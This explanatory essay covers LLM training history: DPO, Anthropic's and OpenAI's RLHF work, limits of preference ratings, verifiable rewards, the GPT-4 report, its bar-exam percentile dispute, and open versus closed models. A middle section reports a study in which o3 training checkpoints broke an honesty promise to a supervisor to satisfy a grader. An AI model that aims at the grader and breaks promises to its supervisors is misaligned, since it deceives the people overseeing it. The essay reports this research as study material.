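The two answers in a ranked pair share a prompt, so subtracting their rewards cancels Z(x). Developers can therefore put the log ratios directly into the reward-model loss and train the language model on the ranked pairs, much as in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Lecture 7* of Stanford's course on language processing, Diyi Yang (2026) spends 25 minutes on DPO and 20 on RLHF.

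So Mu Li was right that the complicated reinforcement learning step was not the only way to use human feedback. But DPO still needs comparisons between answers, so its success doesn't show that more written answers would have been enough.

### Anthropic's version of the method

On 10 March 2023 the channel returned to human feedback with an hour-long video on a paper by Anthropic. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project list names no presenter, and there are no known notes of the opinions in the video, so we can't tell from it whether Mu Li had changed his mind about reinforcement learning. The paper does add to the case for human feedback.

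Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that alignment training improved performance on almost all their language benchmarks, whereas OpenAI had found some losses. They also updated their models about once a week with fresh feedback, which let people judge answers from the newer models. In OpenAI's project, people mostly ranked answers from SFT models, so the reward model learned less about the kind of answer that reinforcement learning produces.

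Bai and colleagues also found that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model (the average of the log ratio in OpenAI's penalty). Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times as much KL divergence.

Anthropic dealt with helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In slides from that month titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Pu Yang (2023) counts the trade-off between them as one of the paper's two main advances. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help with ordinary tasks, and for harmlessness, they tried to provoke it into harmful answers. Pu Yang's figures add up to 118,000 helpfulness examples and 44,000 harmlessness examples.

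OpenAI put helpfulness first in training but told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues admit that their models usually follow an instruction even when that could cause harm, and call this perhaps the models' greatest limitation. No known notes record Mu Li's view of the trade-off. His comment about products concerns only usefulness, but a company selling a chatbot also has to decide which requests the chatbot should refuse.

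### What a preference rating measures

A win rate of 85% means that a particular group of people, following a set of instructions, preferred one model's answers to another's 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues are open about whose preferences these were. The labellers mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI wrote their instructions and answered their questions. The prompts came from customers whom OpenAI had mostly selected from a waitlist. The first people on that list were OpenAI employees, which biased the group of customers towards the company's own networks. There is no record of Mu Li's opinion on this either.

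A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, so the result is weak evidence of what the general public would prefer.

Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%. The models therefore predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller's choices would, and much of their remaining error reflected real disagreement between people. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most of the comparisons, so it often could not tell where people would have disagreed.

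A larger problem is that raters may reward an answer for seeming good. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their instructions, which told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Labellers may then have given cautious wording higher marks, the reward model learned to do the same, and reinforcement learning trained InstructGPT to hedge.

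Raters can also miss errors. The SFT model made things up less often than InstructGPT, yet raters preferred InstructGPT overall. They may have had good reasons, since InstructGPT's answers were better in other ways, but their preference did not measure truthfulness. Preference ratings are good evidence that people find a model more useful, but we can learn little from them about anything the raters cannot easily check.

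### From human raters to automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards seems to avoid the problem of fallible raters, because a confident tone doesn't raise the score when a program checks the answer. AI companies have greatly expanded its use since the InstructGPT video, which is evidence against Mu Li's suggestion that more labelled data might work instead. A checker can score millions of attempts without anyone writing a solution, including attempts at problems that few people could solve.

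But a checker is also an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether models learn to aim at satisfying the grader, meaning whatever process scores their output. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intended.

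The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise the test.

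The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that left out safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests, though more on some than others.

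Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Changing the model's belief about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 points on average. In versions trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

The results show that training for capability can produce this tendency as a side effect. They don't show how the released model behaved, because the o3 versions tested had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to get worse as companies do more reinforcement learning and models become better at recognising their situation. Expanding the training data may not remove it, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward will keep earning high scores.

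Mu Li's advice to label data in the area one cares about still makes sense for building a product. But following it doesn't show whether the resulting model optimizes for the user's task or only for the score. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't show this either, because both kinds of model can earn good ratings.

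## The GPT-4 report: results published without the method

OpenAI trained GPT-4 with human feedback, as it had trained InstructGPT, but published far less about the process. The 98-page GPT-4 report describes how the company built the model in only a few sentences. GPT-4 is a Transformer that accepts images as well as text. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token, using licensed data and public data such as internet text, and then fine-tuned it with RLHF.

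OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, including its size, along with the hardware, amount of compute, dataset construction and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" but didn't say which reason applied to which omission.

The GPT-3 paper listed each data source with its size, filtering and share of the training mix. The GPT-4 report gives only a few details about its data, mostly in passages about testing. Nearly all of the pretraining text dates from before October 2021. OpenAI deliberately added some problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, and accidentally included part of another benchmark, BIG-bench. An appendix also mentions a test on a version of GPT-4 from 16 December 2022, two weeks before the channel published its InstructGPT video.

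OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, so outsiders had to guess it. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) first applies older scaling rules, which would have required about 28 trillion training tokens. That seems too many, so the paper assumes a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, and arrives at 2 trillion tokens and 1.1 trillion parameters. Thompson (2023), in *GPT 4*, lists 1.76 trillion parameters but also calls the model 5.7 times as big as GPT-3, which would make it 1 trillion.

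### Exam scores and the bar exam

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on past papers and practice versions of exams written for people. For multiple-choice questions, the input included solved examples, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. For essays, the model wrote one answer, which one or two paid graders marked. For most exams, OpenAI worked out its prompts on one paper, then ran the model once on a different paper for the final score.

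The table compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The percentiles are OpenAI's estimates.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform Bar Exam (US law) | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
| Biology olympiad semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admissions) | 147 of 170 (25th) | 163 of 170 (80th) |
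| AP English Literature (school) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating 260 (below 5th) | rating 392 (below 5th) |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |

The results are very uneven. On the AMC 10, a candidate who leaves every question blank gets 37.5 points, more than either model.

GPT-4 might have done well on some exams because it had seen the questions in training. To check, OpenAI took three random strings of 50 characters from each question and searched the training text for them. It then scored each exam with and without the matching questions and reported the lower result. On the LSAT, the law-school admission test, 39% of the questions matched, but GPT-4's score rose from 163 to 169 without them, so memorised questions don't seem to explain that score. The search could still miss a reworded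 question, and nobody outside OpenAI can run a better one without the training text.

*GPT4*, a review in the newsletter Interconnects, complains that OpenAI released very little evaluation beyond the exams. That is a little harsh, since the report also covers seven standard benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, up from GPT-3's 79.3% with examples.

The bar exam result got the most attention. OpenAI worked on it with Casetext, a legal-software company, and CodeX, a centre at Stanford. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted the score of 298 for the sake of argument and asked which candidates GPT-4 had outscored. The 90th percentile figure fits February sittings in Illinois, where many candidates were retaking the exam after failing it in July. Other comparison groups give much lower percentiles.

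| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates at a recent July sitting | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez also reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with how the original team graded the essays. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject his conclusion about the percentile. But his comparison group is more informative, because people who have already failed once are a poor benchmark for lawyers in general. A score of 298 would still pass in every state that uses the exam.

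Martínez could do this work without knowing how OpenAI trained GPT-4, because the exam's score distributions were available and he could put questions to the model himself. The report's next major result is much harder for an outsider to check.

### Forecasting GPT-4 from smaller models

A company cannot afford to train a model of GPT-4's size several times to find the best settings. OpenAI therefore tuned its methods on small models and tried to predict how the large one would turn out. For the prediction error, it used the formula

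L(C) = aC^b + c

C is compute and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model could not be certain that the unhappy diner's review would continue with "back".

OpenAI fitted this curve to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. It measured GPT-4's error on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. Achiam and colleagues report that the forecast was highly accurate.

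Prediction error is hard to relate to anything a user cares about, so OpenAI also forecast a coding score. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Averaged over a group of problems P, OpenAI expected

−E_P[ ln pass_rate(C) ] = αC^(−k)

Suppose the left-hand side is 2 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 14%. If k is 0.2 (an invented value), a thousand times as much compute divides the 2 by 1000^0.2, or about 4, giving 0.5, or a pass rate of about 61%.

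The small models used for this forecast were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It says the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

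Some abilities did not follow a smooth curve. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time rather than its outcome. Earlier models got worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The forecasts are better evidence for the bet on scale than GPT-3's curve was, because OpenAI made them before it knew the result, though readers have only the company's word for that. The graphs show compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, not the actual amount, and the report doesn't give the fitted values of a, b and c. Other developers can learn from the report that such forecasts are possible, but they have to work out how to make them.

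### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI also gave the multiple-choice sections to the base model, meaning GPT-4 after pretraining but before RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%. Achiam and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's exam abilities come mainly from pretraining.

Some individual scores changed much more than the average. After RLHF, the score rose on 13 of the 28 tests and fell on 15. Chemistry went up from 58.3% to 71.7%, while microeconomics went down from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of this is probably noise, since the tests are short. On the AMC 12, for example, a rise from 20% to 32% means three more correct answers out of 25. OpenAI left essays out of the comparison because RLHF makes a model better at following instructions, which would have given the finished model an advantage.

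RLHF made a large difference on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of GPT-4's improvement came after RLHF. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained questions from this test.

RLHF also damaged the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, using the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after RLHF.

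The training objectives suggest why. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question with two options, A is correct 70% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average error in pretraining is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p is 0.7, so pretraining rewards an accurate probability. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for giving the better answer. If GPT-4's objective resembled InstructGPT's without the pretraining term, training would multiply the odds of A over B by e^(d/β), where d is A's average advantage in reward. With d at 0.2 and β at 0.1 (again invented values), odds of 7 to 3 would become about 17 to 1. The model would give A a probability of about 95%, although A is still correct only 70% of the time. OpenAI has not published the objective, so this is only a likely explanation.

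OpenAI disclosed more about how it trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. People wrote a set of rules, and a copy of GPT-4 used them to classify answers, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive one or forbidden content. Those classifications became part of the reward. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests. Sharing a safety technique while withholding the rest is consistent with the company's concern about safety, though it also revealed little to competitors.

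### What the channel and Zhang Junlin made of the report

The channel's opinions on GPT-4 are much harder to establish than its opinions on the earlier papers, because no viewer's notes on the video are known. It is also uncertain who presented it, so it would be guesswork to credit Mu Li or Yi Zhu with views on the exams, the forecasts, RLHF or the missing details, with advice for researchers with small budgets, or with predictions about openness or competition.

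Li's company, Boson AI, later built on Llama 3 and benefited directly from Meta's openness, but we can't infer from this whether he thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold its methods.

Zhang Junlin, a researcher at the social network Weibo, gave a fuller Chinese response when he answered a question about GPT-4 on the website Zhihu. *Key Technical Directions Highlighted in the GPT‑4 Report*, a condensed republication of that answer, describes OpenAI becoming steadily less open, releasing GPT-2 itself, then only a paper on GPT-3, and now only an evaluation of GPT-4. The wording is a summariser's, so the outline of the argument is more reliable than particular phrases.

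Zhang expected Meta to choose openness and Google to follow OpenAI into secrecy. He thought Chinese teams would soon have to innovate without relying on published methods. They might reach 60–70% of ChatGPT's performance fairly quickly, but he was unsure whether they would ever match it.

He also saw work that smaller teams could do, such as Alpaca, a Stanford model that imitated ChatGPT cheaply. The Stanford team used an OpenAI model to generate instructions and answers for a few hundred dollars, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Meta model on them. This was a practical way to get a useful assistant, but it depended on Meta's weights and access to OpenAI's model, so it couldn't replace learning how to build either model.

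OpenAI had also released Evals, software for testing language models. Zhang thought Chinese developers especially needed such tools to find their models' weaknesses, but Interconnects called the release a "limp" attempt to get free work from the community in exchange for access to GPT-4. Both can be right, since the software can be useful to outsiders even if OpenAI released it mainly for its own benefit.

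Researchers could also try to recover some of what developers kept secret. *大语言模型发展中的重要问题讨论*, slides from a Chinese course on large language models, describes an attack that recovers the final layer of a small OpenAI model by sending it $20 worth of queries. The attack cost about $2,000 for GPT-3.5. The slides also point to research on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. These methods recover only fragments, but they don't need the developer's cooperation.

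### The dispute over closed reports

In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, one of the most widely shared complaints on the day of the release, the digital-humanities scholar Ben Schmidt (2023) objected that the company "proudly" disclosed nothing about its training set. Without that information, outsiders cannot repeat the training or find out whose writing the model learned from. They also cannot tell whether a better result came from a better method or from more data and compute.

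*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) is far kinder. It praises the GPT-4 report for presenting benchmarks, safety results and limitations together, and considers this an influence on the rest of the industry. The praise is fair, since OpenAI openly says that GPT-4 makes up facts and can be confidently wrong. But Schmidt's complaint was about the data, and a list of faults doesn't help anyone find their causes.

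OpenAI's competitive reason is easy to believe. Published methods save rivals much expensive trial and error, and Zhang's concern that Chinese teams would have to manage without them suggests they had been valuable. Investors may accept this as a reason for secrecy, but it doesn't help readers who want to check the results.

Safety is a better reason for withholding some details than others. An efficient training method could help a careless developer build a powerful model sooner, and OpenAI could not take it back once published. A table of data sources like GPT-3's seems much less likely to help anyone cause harm, so competition seems the likelier motive for leaving it out. OpenAI promised to share more details with third parties who could advise it on weighing safety and competition against the scientific value of openness.

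### Open and closed models since 2023

Other developers soon released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone could download. Dong (东昱晓, 2023), in *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, lists ChatGLM-6B, a small chat model from Tsinghua University, among the early Chinese examples. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison ran Meta's Llama 3.3 on a laptop and considered it as capable as GPT-4. OpenAI's secrecy had therefore kept competitors from matching GPT-4 for less than two years.

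Open weights do not necessarily come with an open method. The Chinese course slides compare six models on 13 items, including training code, data and weights. The table counts only the items that the slides clearly mark as public.

| Model | Public items (of 13) | Pretrained weights | Pretraining data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0 | no | no |
| Llama 2 | 3 | yes | no |
| Qwen | 3 | yes | no |
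| Mistral | 4 | yes | no |
| LLM360 | 10 | yes | yes |
| OLMo | 13 | yes | yes |

Schmidt's complaint also applies to most open-weight models. Someone who downloads Llama 2 can fine-tune it and study its weights, but cannot search its training data for exam questions. Developers of open-weight models tend to publish more than OpenAI did for GPT-4, however. For instance, the companies behind DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3 gave the number of training tokens, 14.8 trillion and 36 trillion respectively.

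By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Zhang was right to doubt that Chinese teams would catch up, but the gap is much smaller than his estimate of 60–70% might have suggested. He was also right about Google, which has kept its strongest models closed.
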